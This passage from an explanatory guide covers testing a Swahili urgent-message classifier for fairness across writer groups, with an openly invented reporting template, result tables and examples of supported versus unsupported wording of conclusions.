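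Reviewers can also add a gap. If none of them know the words that Luo writers mix into their Swahili, they may overrule correct labels on those writers' text. A tester should measure errors by group again after the review, because the classifier's results alone no longer reflect the service that people get.

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) lists research that combines classifiers with human judgement in English, Spanish, German and French. Its list of fairness evaluations covers nine languages, including Arabic, but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Studies of sub-Saharan languages may exist outside that list. For now, a Kenyan clinic or platform would do better to run its own trial than to assume that human review closes the gap.

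### A reporting template

Some gap will usually remain, and users of the classifier need to know how large it is. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity recommend that evaluations combine measures of accuracy and fairness with human assessment. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate fairness alongside accuracy whenever they choose a model, a prompt or a way of selecting examples, because neither predicts the other.

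The following template puts this into practice for a classifier that looks for urgent messages. All the entries are invented. The first part describes the test:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Label Swahili messages from patients "urgent" or "not urgent" |
| Model version | Model X 2.1, run on 9 November 2026 |
| Prompt | "Rate the urgency of this message from 0 to 100", in Swahili, with no worked examples; full text attached |
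| Threshold | 50 for every group |
| How the team recorded group membership | Writers chose from a list that included "other" and "prefer not to say"; 140 declined, and the results leave them out |
| Source of labels | Two Swahili-speaking nurses read each message without knowing the writer's group; a third settled disagreements |
| Direction of ratios | Each group's rate divided by group A's; below 1 means fewer "urgent" labels, and so slower replies |
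| Comparisons | Groups B and C with group A, on three rates each; the team chose all six before the test |

The second part gives the results, with one message per person and 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive-prediction rate | 32.5% (30–35) | 31.0% (27–35) | 20.5% (15–27) | 30.9% (29–33) |
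| Ratio to group A | 1 | 0.95 (0.83–1.10) | 0.63 (0.47–0.84) | – |
| True-positive rate | 85% (81–88) | 80% (74–85) | 45% (33–58) | 79.5% (76–83) |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The classifier misses 33 of the 60 urgent messages from group C, yet it appears to work well if only the last column is considered. Overall, it classifies about 87% of messages correctly and finds four in five urgent ones. Group C's urgent messages are only a tenth of all urgent messages, so including them lowers the overall true-positive rate by less than 4 points.

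The average can improve even while results for the failing group get worse. Suppose version 2.2 finds 90% of group A's urgent messages but only 30% of group C's, with no change for group B. The overall true-positive rate rises from 79.5% to 81%, and a developer who tracks only that figure would release the new version.

The developer can use the AUC row to choose a remedy. Group C's AUC is much lower than the others, so the classifier has trouble telling that group's urgent messages from its other messages, and a separate threshold for the group would be a poor fix. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to find 85% of group C's urgent messages would also flag about 45% of its other messages, up from 10%. The developer should first look at the wording of the missed messages, and then consider adding more labelled examples from group C.

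### Wording the conclusions

A test result applies to the model version, people and task that were tested. The table below uses the invented results for groups A, B and C and adds two possible results of a remedy.

| Result | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates of 85% and 45% | "Version 2.1 missed 55% of urgent messages from group C and 15% from group A." | "The model misreads group C's dialect." |
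| A ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.10 | "We found no clear difference between groups A and B. Group B's rate could plausibly be 17% lower or 10% higher." | "The model is fair to group B." |
| A ratio of 1 after a threshold change | "Both groups now get 'urgent' labels equally often." | "We have removed the bias." |
| Higher average accuracy in Swahili after further pretraining | "Average accuracy in Swahili rose." | "The model now works better for every Swahili-speaking community." |

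A rewording test could support the claim about dialect in the first row.

Claims about what a remedy achieved need similar care. Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB* compares eight small models on 2,569 Swahili multiple-choice questions. Some had extra pretraining on African languages, but those models handled chat instructions badly and were given a different kind of prompt. The paper therefore describes the score differences as "comparative outcomes" and doesn't attribute them to the pretraining. The AfriqueLLM results allow a stronger statement because they compare the same model before and after further pretraining. A developer could write that further pretraining on ordinary text raised Gemma 3 4B's inference accuracy in African languages by six points, but would also need to report the English score to claim that it narrowed the gap with English.
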